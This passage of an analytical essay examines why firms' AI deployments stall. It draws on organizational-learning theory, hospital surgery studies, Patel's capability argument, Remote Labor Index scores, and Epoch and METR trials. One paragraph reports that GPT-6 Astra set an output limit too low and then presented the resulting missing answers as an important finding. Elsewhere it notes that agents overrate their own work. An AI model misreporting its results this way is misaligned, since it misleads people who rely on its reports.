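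According to Levitt and March, a trap is less likely when the new routine is much better than the old one and when people learn it quickly. If the AI process improved by 10 a week instead of 5, it would reach 100 by week 4 and pass the review. But learning quickly which routine to choose raises the risk, because the firm gives up on each candidate before it has practiced it. A firm that replaces its AI tool every four weeks, starting from 70 each time, will never get a result above 85, however good the tools are. This is a hazard when new models arrive every few months, unless skill with one carries over to the next.

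The example assumes steady improvement, but learning curves generally flatten. In research on aircraft manufacturing that Levitt and March describe, the labor cost of the nth airframe was roughly C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the labor cost of the first airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, every doubling of the total number built cuts the labor cost per airframe by about 20%. The first 20% cut comes with the second airframe, the next with the fourth, and the one after that with the eighth. A manager who projects the first four weeks of a pilot forward in a straight line will therefore often expect too much.

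The curve could also flatten below 100. Suppose the AI process yields 70, 75, 80 and 85 in the first four weeks and then stays at 90. The figures at the review would be the same as those in the table, but cancelling would now be the right decision and would save 10 units every week. In this case the technology-deficit account is correct, and more practice won't close the gap. A better model could help by raising the ceiling or the starting point. If the pilot began at 80 and kept improving by 5 units a week, it would reach 100 at week 5 and recover its losses by week 9.

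Even a firm that waits may misread the result. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people are convinced that they have learned something but have the causes wrong. Almost any routine looks successful in a boom, and none does if the target is high enough. A firm that demands an immediate profit from every AI pilot may therefore conclude that "AI doesn't work here" from results that had little to do with how well it ran the pilots. People's interests also affect how they judge results. New leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did, which can hurt a pilot that changes sponsors. Advocates of a policy tend to explain its failure by saying that the firm did not pursue it vigorously enough. Some consultants explain stalled AI projects this way, though they may be right.

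### Single-loop and double-loop learning

In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Schön (1996) distinguish two ways a firm can correct its mistakes. Learning is single-loop when people change what they do to reach the same goal, and double-loop when they also change the goal, or the values and norms that define good performance. They borrowed the distinction from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, one of whose examples is a heating system. A thermostat set to 20 degrees opens and closes a valve to keep the room at 20, which corresponds to single-loop learning. Changing the setting corresponds to double-loop learning. The thermostat cannot do that itself, because no temperature reading shows whether 20 is the right target.

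Most errors need only the first kind of learning. If a product is defective, engineers can change the production method and leave the quality standard alone. Argyris and Schön describe a chemical company that needed the second kind. It set up a research division to help it grow, and the division invented products that the company could sell only by entering consumer markets it did not know. But its managers also valued predictable operations, so a more efficient division would have made the conflict worse. The managers had to notice that they wanted two incompatible things and work out why they wanted each. If the chief executive had overruled one side, the dispute would have ended, but Argyris and Schön would not call that learning.

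Habits that Argyris and Schön call defensive routines keep firms from getting that far. People look for a scapegoat, hide their intentions, try to keep control of the conversation and treat the most important issues as undiscussable. They learn these routines from experience and can become attached to them because they have worked out how to live with them. Managers who are good at spotting an ordinary error, such as a late delivery, may miss the arrangements that keep producing errors and stop people from mentioning them.

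This can easily happen in an AI pilot. Suppose a director has promised the board that a chatbot will handle 70% of customer contacts, and the pilot team comes to think the target is a mistake. The team reports the chatbot's wrong answers but not its doubts about the target, so the director concludes that the bot needs more rules. Argyris (1982) similarly criticized firms that respond to trouble by adding quality-control checks, because the checkers work under the same management assumptions and soon have quality problems of their own.

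### A support bot that gives wrong answers

Suppose the bot closes 700 of 1,000 customer contacts without involving an employee and gets 140 of those wrong. The firm finds that many of the errors concern refunds and adds a rule that sends refund questions to an employee. The rule diverts 100 of the 700 contacts, including 80 of the wrong answers. This is single-loop learning, and it cuts wrong answers from 140 to 60. But the share of contacts that the bot closes alone, the firm's measure of success, falls from 70% to 60%. Managers who answer for that figure have a reason to loosen the rule. If they keep it, the next group of errors brings another rule. Li and Zhao describe this accumulation of guardrails as a symptom of firms that record what went wrong without revising their understanding of the task.

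Double-loop learning would start by questioning the measure. If the firm counted customers who got a correct answer from either the bot or an employee, the rule would raise the figure from 860 to 940 out of 1,000, assuming employees answered correctly. The firm might then ask why the bot got refunds wrong and find that employees had been granting exceptions that no policy mentioned. It would then have to decide who may have a refund. It would also need to reconsider staffing, since employees now take 400 contacts instead of 300. The extra contacts are harder than average, so the old time limit per contact may no longer make sense.

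Firms can also change their goals without deciding to. Wolfe, Choe and Kidd (2025), in *The Architecture of AI Transformation*, describe chatbots that first draft replies for employees, then handle whole categories of questions, and finally replace a tier of staff. Response time or cost per contact seems to justify each step, but nobody chooses the final result. The paper is theoretical, and one of its authors works for the consultancy Avanade, but the mechanism fits the example because the measure stays the same while the work changes.

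A better model would reduce the wrong answers whether the firm had added the rule or questioned the measure. It could not account for an exception that nobody had supplied, though a system that detected its own uncertainty and prompted an employee might obtain it. Single-loop learning is sometimes enough. If the bot's errors come from an outdated price list, the firm only needs to replace the list. A developer faces the same choice between a patch and a deeper revision, as OpenAI did after withdrawing a GPT-4o update in 2025, but unlike most of its customers, it can also retrain the model.

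### Learning inferred after the fact

Double-loop learning is hard to observe because nobody can see a firm's assumptions directly. Researchers tend to infer them from what the firm did, often when they already know the outcome. They may then conclude that the firm must have rethought its goals if the deployment succeeded, or that defensive routines must have prevented this if it stalled. That reasoning is as circular as inferring low absorptive capacity from a stall.

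Argyris and Schön concede part of the objection. They accept that organizational learning has fuzzy edges and that people tend to label learning "dysfunctional" or "limited" only after seeing the result. The boundary between single-loop and double-loop learning also varies between sources. Argyris and Schön count a change in assumptions about how to reach a goal as single-loop if the underlying values stay the same, while Li and Zhao describe double-loop learning as the revision of governing assumptions. By Argyris and Schön's stricter definition, a firm that discovers it had misunderstood its own refund policy and corrects the bot has done only single-loop learning.

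Some theorists go further and hold that only individuals can learn. Argyris and Schön answer that individuals can inquire on an organization's behalf, and that the organization has learned when the result passes into its shared procedures and records and changes how it acts. This suggests checking whether a change outlasts the employee who introduced it. A researcher could also list observable signs of learning in advance: whether the firm redefined its measure of success, moved the authority to overrule the system, or redesigned jobs. Someone who doesn't know how the deployment turned out could then use the list to score records made before the outcome was clear.

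Success in production is a poor sign of learning, because double-loop learning can end a project. The chemical company's managers might have examined both of their aims, decided that the research was unlikely to pay, and lowered their expectations for growth. Argyris and Schön regard that as a legitimate result of inquiry. A firm that withdraws its support bot after rethinking what customers need is usually counted as having a stalled deployment, but it may have learned more than a firm that kept its bot and added forty rules.

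### Sixteen hospitals and one surgical technique

*Disrupted Routines* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2001), the best-known field study of routines and new technology, followed 16 American hospitals that adopted the same technique for minimally invasive heart surgery. In a conventional operation, the surgeon cuts through the breastbone, sees the heart and clamps the aorta, the body's main artery, from outside. In the new one, the surgeon works through a small cut between the ribs and blocks the aorta with a balloon threaded in through a blood vessel. The surgeon can neither see nor feel the balloon, so the anesthesiologist, the nurse and the technician who runs the heart-lung machine have to watch it on monitors and speak up if it moves, although nurses had rarely interrupted surgeons before.

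The researchers conducted 165 interviews over five months in 1998. They ranked the hospitals by how successfully they had adopted the technique, using clinical data on all 669 operations they performed with it in their first six months, and compared the top seven with the bottom seven. In the early operations, teams at all seven successful hospitals, but only two of the others, had psychological safety, a shared belief that the team won't punish someone for speaking up in good faith. Surgeons actively coached their teams at all seven successful hospitals and at one of the others. The successful teams also followed a recognizable sequence. The surgeon chose and motivated the members, the team rehearsed, and it then alternated between operating and reviewing how the operations had gone.

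Size, resources, academic status, a history of innovation and support from senior management did not distinguish the departments that succeeded from those that failed. Edmondson and colleagues had expected stable team membership to help, but it did not. They warn that all 16 departments were among the best, so they might have missed a factor that matters a great deal across ordinary hospitals.

*Framing for Learning* (Edmondson, 2003) describes four of the hospitals under invented names. At "Chelsea", an academic center with strong management support, the surgeon in charge had performed 60 of these operations elsewhere and had advised the manufacturer on the design. He did not see the technique as a big change, skipped the team's rehearsal and offered little guidance. The hospital eventually abandoned the technique. At "Mountain", a community hospital with little history of innovation, a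 junior surgeon told the team that the project depended on them. Mountain became one of the manufacturer's most successful customers. "Janus" succeeded although its management opposed the purchase.

Chelsea's failure is compatible with Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity. On a simple reading of the theory, Chelsea should have done best, but Cohen and Levinthal had written that an expert gatekeeper is not enough if colleagues lack the background to follow. The theory does not explain why the surgeon left his colleagues behind.

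The hospitals' results also show that an early review can mislead managers into stopping a team that would later do well. The manufacturer had estimated that teams would match the speed of conventional surgery after about eight operations, but most took 30 to 40. In a companion study, Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001) measured operating times for 660 patients at the same 16 sites, whose teams had all attended the same three-day course. One of the fastest-learning teams was slower than average for its first seven operations, according to a summary by INFORMS (2001), the society that publishes the journal. The researchers estimated that by its fiftieth operation this team took about 132 minutes, compared with 220 for the average team.

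The 2001 study covered too few hospitals to establish a cause, though it can suggest one. Edmondson and colleagues ran no statistical tests because they considered their sample too small, and they described their ideas as speculative. The contrast is unlikely to be chance. If nine of 14 teams had psychological safety and it had nothing to do with success, all seven successful teams would be among the nine about 1% of the time. But the researchers looked at many factors, and the strongest of many would show a contrast this large by chance more often than that. Their evidence of safety also came from interviews, and people whose project is going badly may remember the surgeon less kindly. People may also stop speaking up because the project is failing.

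Because every hospital used the same device, the study can only help explain why results differed between hospitals. Nurses had to speak up because the surgeon could not see the balloon. With an easier design, some of the failing teams might have succeeded without learning to do so. An AI deployment that needs employees to catch the system's errors likewise depends on their willingness to report them, and would depend on it less if the system made fewer errors.

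### What would count against these theories

The competency trap and absorptive capacity differ most in what they imply for firms that are already good at a task. Under absorptive capacity, related experience should help a firm adopt a new technology, but under the competency trap it makes the firm more likely to give up early. If two firms' AI processes follow the curve in the table, and their old processes yield 80 and 120 a week, a review at week 4 shows the weaker firm a gain of 5 and the stronger firm a loss of 35. Even if the stronger firm learned twice as fast, its AI process would yield only 100 by then, and the firm would cancel two weeks before the new process matched the old one. If firms with the best existing processes abandoned AI pilots least often, in work of equal difficulty, the trap could not be a major cause of stalls.

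| Idea | What it predicts about AI deployments | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine as memory | A tool that worked in a pilot does worse at the next site unless experienced users go with it | New sites match the pilot with only the software and the manual |
| Routine as truce | Tools that shift control or make staff easier to monitor stall more often, even where staff understand them well | Such tools stall no more often than equally difficult ones that leave everyone's position alone |
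| Double-loop learning | Among firms with the same model, those that revise measures and jobs after early errors do better than those that only add rules | The two groups do equally well, or the rule-adders catch up as soon as a better model arrives |
| Psychological safety | Teams in the same firm, with the same training, get very different results depending on whether members report errors | Results vary little between teams, or vary only with skill |

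The startup experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning tests few of these predictions, because young firms have had little time to settle into truces or perfect an old process. A better test would take established firms, measure their existing processes beforehand, and randomly assign some pilots to a review at week 4 and others to one at week 13. If the pilots reviewed at week 13 succeeded no more often, the early cancellations were probably sound, and the AI process probably could not have become good enough.

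## The case that the technology falls short

Cancelling an AI pilot early is a mistake only if the system could have become good enough for the work. In two essays published in June and December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that for most jobs it could not. His is the purest version of the technology-deficit account because he places almost none of the blame on firms.

In June, Patel rejected the idea that stodgy management explained why the largest American companies made little use of language models. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write for his podcast. These were short tasks with text as input and output, which ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was discouraged that the models did not get better. A human assistant improves with a little feedback, but Patel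 could only rewrite a model's instructions.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, widened this into a general argument, which has four steps:

1. AI models do not get better at a job by doing it.
2. Most jobs depend on skills and knowledge specific to one workplace, which people pick up by working there.
3. A system that learned as people do would spread through firms very quickly, whatever the firms' faults.
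4. AI has not spread that way, and AI companies earn very little compared with what firms pay knowledge workers.

Patel concludes that people who blame slow adoption are making excuses for the models. But even if all four steps of his argument are true, they show only that current systems are less capable than a good employee. Whether such a system pays for itself can still depend on whether the firm knows where to use it.

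### Learning on the job

Patel uses a dinner conversation with a biologist and an AI researcher to show how much of a job is specific to one workplace. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth employing. A lab would need one training run for the way it prepares its slides and another for its next small task, whereas a person needs only some explanation and practice.

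Patel also notes that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which he argues would be pointless if they expected models to learn on the job soon. But the spending could still make sense, because teaching a common skill once, during training, is cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but he thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to a single company.

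Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, in 2025. He agreed that language models will not learn as people do, but he didn't think they need to. In his view, Patel has described "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", which developers can solve with better software around the model. The software would collect what a person knows about a job and give it to the model each time, and the model would work out the rest. When Lambert asked, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything he had written for his newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Some models could already take in a million at once. He expected models to handle such material better in 2026, and to offer something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

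Lambert's solution leaves part of the problem for the firm to solve. He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model could read, and he had not tried it with his own newsletter. An insurer whose know-how sits in the heads of two claims handlers can give a model little of it until somebody writes it down. Patel could answer that a new employee can learn it without anybody writing it down first. The two agree that the tools of 2025 did not build up this knowledge by themselves, but disagree about whether more context will make up for that.

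The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work in October 2026. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 many examples of the group's house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a cluttered chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one. A single chart proves little, but the models were also generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at well-defined tasks such as coding. At least for this kind of work, giving a model the context was not enough for it to do the work well.

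Patel expected the gap to close gradually. He thought that in 2026 AI companies would release something they called continual learning, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years.

### The skilled immigrant

Economists expect firms to take years to adopt a new technology. Patel replies with an argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately. Byrnes says that however they do it, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do what people can) will be able to do it too.

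Patel adds that such an AI would be easier for a firm to bring in than a person. It could read the firm's messages and documents in minutes and copy the skills of the firm's other AI workers. Hiring people is also risky because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but a firm could start another copy of a model it had already vetted.

One problem with the comparison is that the immigrant joins a firm that already knows how to employ people. It has contracts, a payroll, managers used to supervising staff, and a settled idea of who is responsible for mistakes. Firms developed these over generations, and much of this doesn't carry over to software. Even with all this in place, as Cohen and Levinthal observed, technical hires take a long time to become useful. The example also leaves out immigrants who are less likely to succeed, such as a foreign-trained doctor who may work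 for years in a lesser job before a licensing body recognizes the degree.

Much of Byrnes's argument still holds, though, because he compares AI to entrepreneurial immigrants, who can start a business if nobody hires them. If AI systems could do that, or if new firms could staff themselves with AI from the first day, established firms with slow routines would lose customers to these competitors. Organizational inertia would then delay the spread of AI only until the competitors caught up. Byrnes's point is therefore persuasive for an AI as capable as a skilled person. But every system that firms have tried so far is weaker than that, and his point leaves open how much a weaker system depends on the firm that buys it.

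### What low revenue shows

Patel treats the revenue of AI companies as a measure of what their models can do. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below that. If those workers earn $30 trillion, his estimate implies revenue of $3 billion. OpenAI alone took in more than that in 2025, so three orders of magnitude would have been closer even then. Anthropic reported that its annual revenue rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Models did not acquire a humanlike ability to learn on the job in those four months, so the lack of that ability cannot have been the only thing holding back spending.

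Revenue also depends on price. Suppose an AI system used $600 worth of computing a year to do all the work of an employee who earns $60,000. Patel expects competition among AI companies to stay fierce. If it kept prices close to cost, they would earn 1% of the wages they replaced, or $300 billion of $30 trillion. Revenue of $30 billion is still evidence for Patel because it is well short of that, but the gap in this example is a factor of ten rather than the ten thousand in his comparison.

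### 240 paid projects

Giving AI systems work outside a firm is a more direct way to find out what they lack. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built a test from jobs that people had been paid to do. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, bought 550 samples of past work and kept 240. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

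Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's result. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three trained evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time. The standard is demanding, because a second freelancer working from the same brief would probably not always match the first.

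When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Evaluators marked 46% of AI results as poor in quality and 36% as incomplete, and some had more than one fault. About 18% contained corrupted or empty files. In one typical failure, a video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

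These are not failures to learn on the job. The professional who did each project also supplied its brief and files, so the materials contain what a stranger needs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The index therefore measures ordinary competence and leaves out the on-the-job learning that Patel considers decisive. Agents could score 100% on it and still be unable to pick up a firm's unwritten rules. The freelance market also limits Patel's second step, since clients pay for a good deal of work that outsiders can do with a brief and some files.

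Scores rose steeply over the following year. The table lists each system, the share of projects it passed and the equivalent number of projects.

| Published | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
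| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November scores come from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The best score has doubled about every three months. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* gave a slightly higher score for Fable 5, 16.1%. Export controls had cut that run short after 218 of its 240 projects, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). If the model had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

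Part of the rise comes from the scaffolding, meaning the software around the model and the resources it gets. The October 2025 agents could spend at most $30 on each project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public list of scores. For the July 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. It also added a second agent as a critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for revision until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

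Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same software, so the model probably accounts for most of the difference between 8.3% and 15.8%. The earlier rise came from both better models and a newer setup, and their effects can't be separated because the list has no score for an October 2025 model in the newer setup. A firm could copy every part of that setup. To the extent that a critic and a larger budget raised the scores, the agents of 2025 could do more than their users got from them, and a firm can learn how to get it.

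### From a passing score to a return

Whether an AI with a score like this would save a firm money depends on costs. Suppose a firm tries the AI first and hires a freelancer only when the AI fails. If the AI costs c for each project, the freelancer costs H and the AI succeeds with probability p, the firm pays c + (1 − p)H on average, which saves money only if pH is greater than c. With c at $150 and H at $633, the AI has to succeed more than 24% of the time. Fable 5 would have lost money at 15.8%, and a system that passes 41.3% would save some. On a $200 project, the AI would have to succeed more than 75% of the time. The $150 is the most an agent could spend on a project, and the calculation ignores the cost of checking the results.

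Checking AI work is harder than Patel's account of vetted copies suggests. In one of the index's projects, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. Only somebody who opened the 3D file would have noticed the mismatch. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and tuned it until it matched human evaluators on older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people had passed 6.3%. A firm that doesn't know how to inspect the AI work it buys is in much the same position as an employer who can't tell good applicants from bad ones.

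Managers also cannot easily guess which projects to hand over to agents. Success on the index did not fall with the length of the job, although in coding, agents fail more often on jobs that take people longer. Agents finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The mapping problem would be much smaller if AI systems failed at the same tasks that people find hard.

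### An office that tested its own jobs

Epoch's test is closer to employment because it uses tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and judges the results by the group's own standards. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from graphics to short research articles. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work. Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it, and the criteria that the models met may have been the easier ones.

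One of the failures would have been hard to spot from the finished report. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A colleague who knew how the experiment worked would have caught the mistake, but a busy manager might have missed it.

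Epoch repeated the exercise with newer systems, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. But the test leaves out work that AI has already taken over. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Dropping the tasks that models pass keeps the test useful for comparing new models, but the scores then understate how much AI has changed the office's work.

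Any such score depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel, 2026) poses hard problems in fields such as chip design, law and trading, and the best model scored 12%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time. None of these figures measures the share of a firm's work that AI can do. Changes in the scores are more informative, such as the gain in computer use, which the Center for AI Safety had named in July as one of the things agents were worst at.

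### Why people still check the work

The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues found that coding agents raised the number of code changes much more than the number of releases, but it left open why. Epoch's results help explain the gap. The models did better at coding than at open-ended tasks, but a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes in their work. That suggests firms keep human review partly because the technology makes mistakes, and not just out of habit.

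Reviewers also have to catch answers that a model guessed. A model that often guesses wrong can still be the better choice. Suppose one model answers 90 questions in 100 correctly and gives a wrong guess on 60% of the rest, while another answers 60 correctly and gives a wrong guess on 10% of the rest. The first gives six wrong answers and the second four, but the first also gives 30 more right ones. A firm that uses AI to brainstorm would want the first, and a firm that sends answers straight to customers might prefer the second. Costa argues that leading models score so nearly alike on public tests that the choice among them seldom matters. But a test that counts only right answers doesn't measure wrong guesses, so two firms that bought models with the same score could still get very different error rates.

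### Two trials with experienced developers

The evaluation organization METR has come closest to measuring what happens when tools improve while people and work stay similar. In the first half of 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When allowed AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

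The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had done so by 20%, although it had slowed them down. Survey respondents who say AI saves them time can therefore be wrong. Becker and colleagues thought several factors contributed to the slowdown: the developers knew their own code very well, the projects were large, and the AI was unreliable enough that developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also thought the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about each project, the deficit Patel describes.

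METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI this time, and new recruits finished 4% faster. Both results are consistent with no effect, because the margins of error run from 38% faster to 9% slower for returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for new recruits.

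METR explained that developers' choices had distorted these figures. Some refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 60% and does nothing for the other half, so the true average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only the second half, the trial will find no saving. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by more than its data showed, and decided to change the trial's design.

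Developers who took part in both trials went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, as the technology-deficit account predicts when the tools get better. But they had also had more months of practice with AI, so some of the gain could be their own learning. New recruits gained less, though the margins of error are too wide to conclude much from the difference. Neither trial shows how much the tools of late 2026 help. In later tests, METR found that public models' abilities in AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

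### Why one model gives different firms different results

In October 2025 the best agent failed 234 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though it had every file it needed. That weakness was enough to explain why a firm could not hand over whole projects like these. The success rate rose to 41.3% over the next thirteen months, and no customer's reorganization contributed to the rise. Tests run outside firms are therefore good evidence of what the technology can do and how its capability is changing. But each test gives one model one score in one setup, which can't explain why two firms that buy the same model get opposite results.

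The technology still affects how much such firms' results differ. Suppose two firms use the same model to process 100 documents. A correct document saves $10, and an error that reaches a customer costs $100. Firm A pays $2 to check each document, catches all the errors and redoes those documents by hand, which saves nothing on them. Firm B has never worked out how to check its documents, so its errors reach customers.

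| Share the model gets right | Firm A (checks) | Firm B (doesn't check) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +$600 | −$1,200 |
| 95% | +$750 | +$450 |
| 99% | +$790 | +$890 |

When the model is 80% accurate, the whole difference between the two firms comes from how they are run, since the model is equally accurate for both. When accuracy improves to 95%, Firm B's stalled deployment becomes profitable even though the firm has learned nothing. At 99%, Firm B overtakes Firm A, whose checks now cost more than the errors they prevent, and Firm A needs to unlearn the routine that made it successful.

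## What surveys of firms report

Model test scores don't account for the firm that buys the model, so researchers have also asked executives how their own AI projects went. The best-known result, that 95% of generative AI pilots fail, comes from one of the smallest of these studies. Commentators have cited it as evidence for both explanations of stalled deployments.

### Where the 95% comes from

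Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI initiatives. Because they asked about pilots launched since January 2024, many of the tools ran on models that are now two years old.

The 95% figure is for AI tools built for a specific task. Of every 100 organizations, 20 had piloted such a tool and 5 of those had succeeded, a success rate of 25%. The 95% includes the 80 that never ran a pilot. Rob Wiblin of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours made this point in a 2026 critique, after the figure had appeared in dozens of publications and contributed to a fall in technology shares.

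The journalists' mistake originated in the report by Challapally and colleagues. Its summary describes the 5% as both the share of organizations that reached production and the share of pilots "extracting millions in value". Elsewhere, the report describes it as the share of custom tools that reach production. These are different quantities, because one firm may run many pilots.

The study also defines success inconsistently. The note to its chart requires a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, while its appendix requires only deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets. The study measured returns six months after the pilot, and Wiblin objects that this counts a project as a failure if it breaks even or will become profitable next year. For example, a tool that costs $100,000 to set up and saves $10,000 a month is still $40,000 behind after six months and starts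 to make money in the eleventh. But the standard is loose in another respect, because it relies on what users or executives said, and nobody checked the accounts. Wiblin's interpretation that a quarter of custom projects rapidly turned a profit therefore goes further than the data.

The sample is too small to support either percentage. Five percent of 52 organizations is two or three. If three succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 16%. About ten organizations would have run a pilot, and three successes out of ten give an interval from 7% to 65%. Even these ranges assume a random sample, but these organizations had agreed to discuss their AI projects. Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), the Fortune article that made the figure famous, gives much larger numbers, 150 interviews and 350 employees. According to Wiblin, reporters could not easily check the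 numbers because readers had to fill in a form to request the study.

Another widely repeated finding is that bought tools succeed 67% of the time and tools built in-house 33%. Estrada wrote that internal builds succeed "only one-third as often", which would be 22%. The 33% does not fit the 25% success rate for pilots, since the overall rate would then have to be at least 33%. Estrada's 22% fits only if firms had built about 93% of the piloted tools in-house. The 67% and 33% may instead be shares of the successful deployments, because the chart labels them as percentages of deployments and they add up to about 100%. Challapally and colleagues admit that they lack precise data on how many projects firms attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate. They did see far more attempts to build than to buy, so buying would have the higher success rate on either reading. But they warn that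 firms that buy may differ in other ways from firms that build.

### Two meanings of "learning gap"

Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on a "learning gap". They mostly mean that the tools do not retain feedback, adapt to context or improve over time. To fix this, they propose a different kind of product, AI agents with lasting memory.

Many readers took the phrase to mean that firms had failed to learn. In Fortune, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) explained it as people and organizations not understanding how to use the tools or design workflows around them. Estrada applied it to both tools and organizations, although Challapally had told her that general tools stall in firms because they don't learn from workflows or adapt to them. Two months later, *Billions spent, (almost) zero returns* (Conklin, 2025) cited the 95% figure and said,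 "The technology works." Conklin, who runs Torch, a company that sells leadership coaching, blamed firms for not equipping their leaders to manage the change.

Challapally and colleagues add to the confusion over what stalls deployments. Their summary names learning as the core barrier, but a later chapter says that the dominant barrier is organizational design, and that firms do better when they let line managers run AI projects. They also list the belief that model quality holds AI back as a myth. But much work requires memory, so a tool without it is deficient even if its model answers single questions well. The corporate lawyer who complained that ChatGPT forgot her clients' preferences still preferred it to a specialized contract tool for which her firm had paid $50,000. She found that tool's summaries rigid, even though the vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. The problem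 was probably the vendor's product, and learning by her firm would not have made the summaries more flexible.

The survey's ranking of barriers points the other way at first sight. Executives and frontline users rated how often they met each of five obstacles, on a scale from 1 to 10. They put them in this order:

1. unwillingness to adopt new tools
2. concerns about the quality of the model's output
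3. poor user experience
4. lack of executive sponsorship
5. difficult change management

Three of the five items on the list concern the organization, including the first, and none is a tool's inability to learn. The evidence for that problem comes from a separate chart about using AI in core work, which shows complaints that the tool doesn't learn from feedback, needs too much context each time, can't be customized and breaks in unusual cases. These are all faults of the tool, so the chart could hardly have led to an organizational diagnosis.

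"Unwillingness to adopt new tools" may reflect objections to a particular tool rather than resistance to AI. At more than 90% of the companies, workers already used personal AI tools for their jobs, and the same people described their employers' tools as unreliable. An employee who turns down a company chatbot and goes back to ChatGPT is rejecting only that chatbot, possibly for good reason. The ranking also combines answers from executives who sponsored the projects and people who had to use the results. If sponsors blamed the staff and staff blamed the tool, the average would not show that disagreement.

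Challapally and colleagues also asked whether people would give a task to an AI or to a junior colleague. For quick tasks such as emails and summaries, 70% chose AI. For complex projects, such as client management and work lasting several weeks, 90% chose the person. They attribute the difference to memory and adaptability rather than intelligence. But a project of several weeks is also longer and harder than an email. In late 2025, agents failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index even though they had every file they needed, so they must have lacked more than memory.

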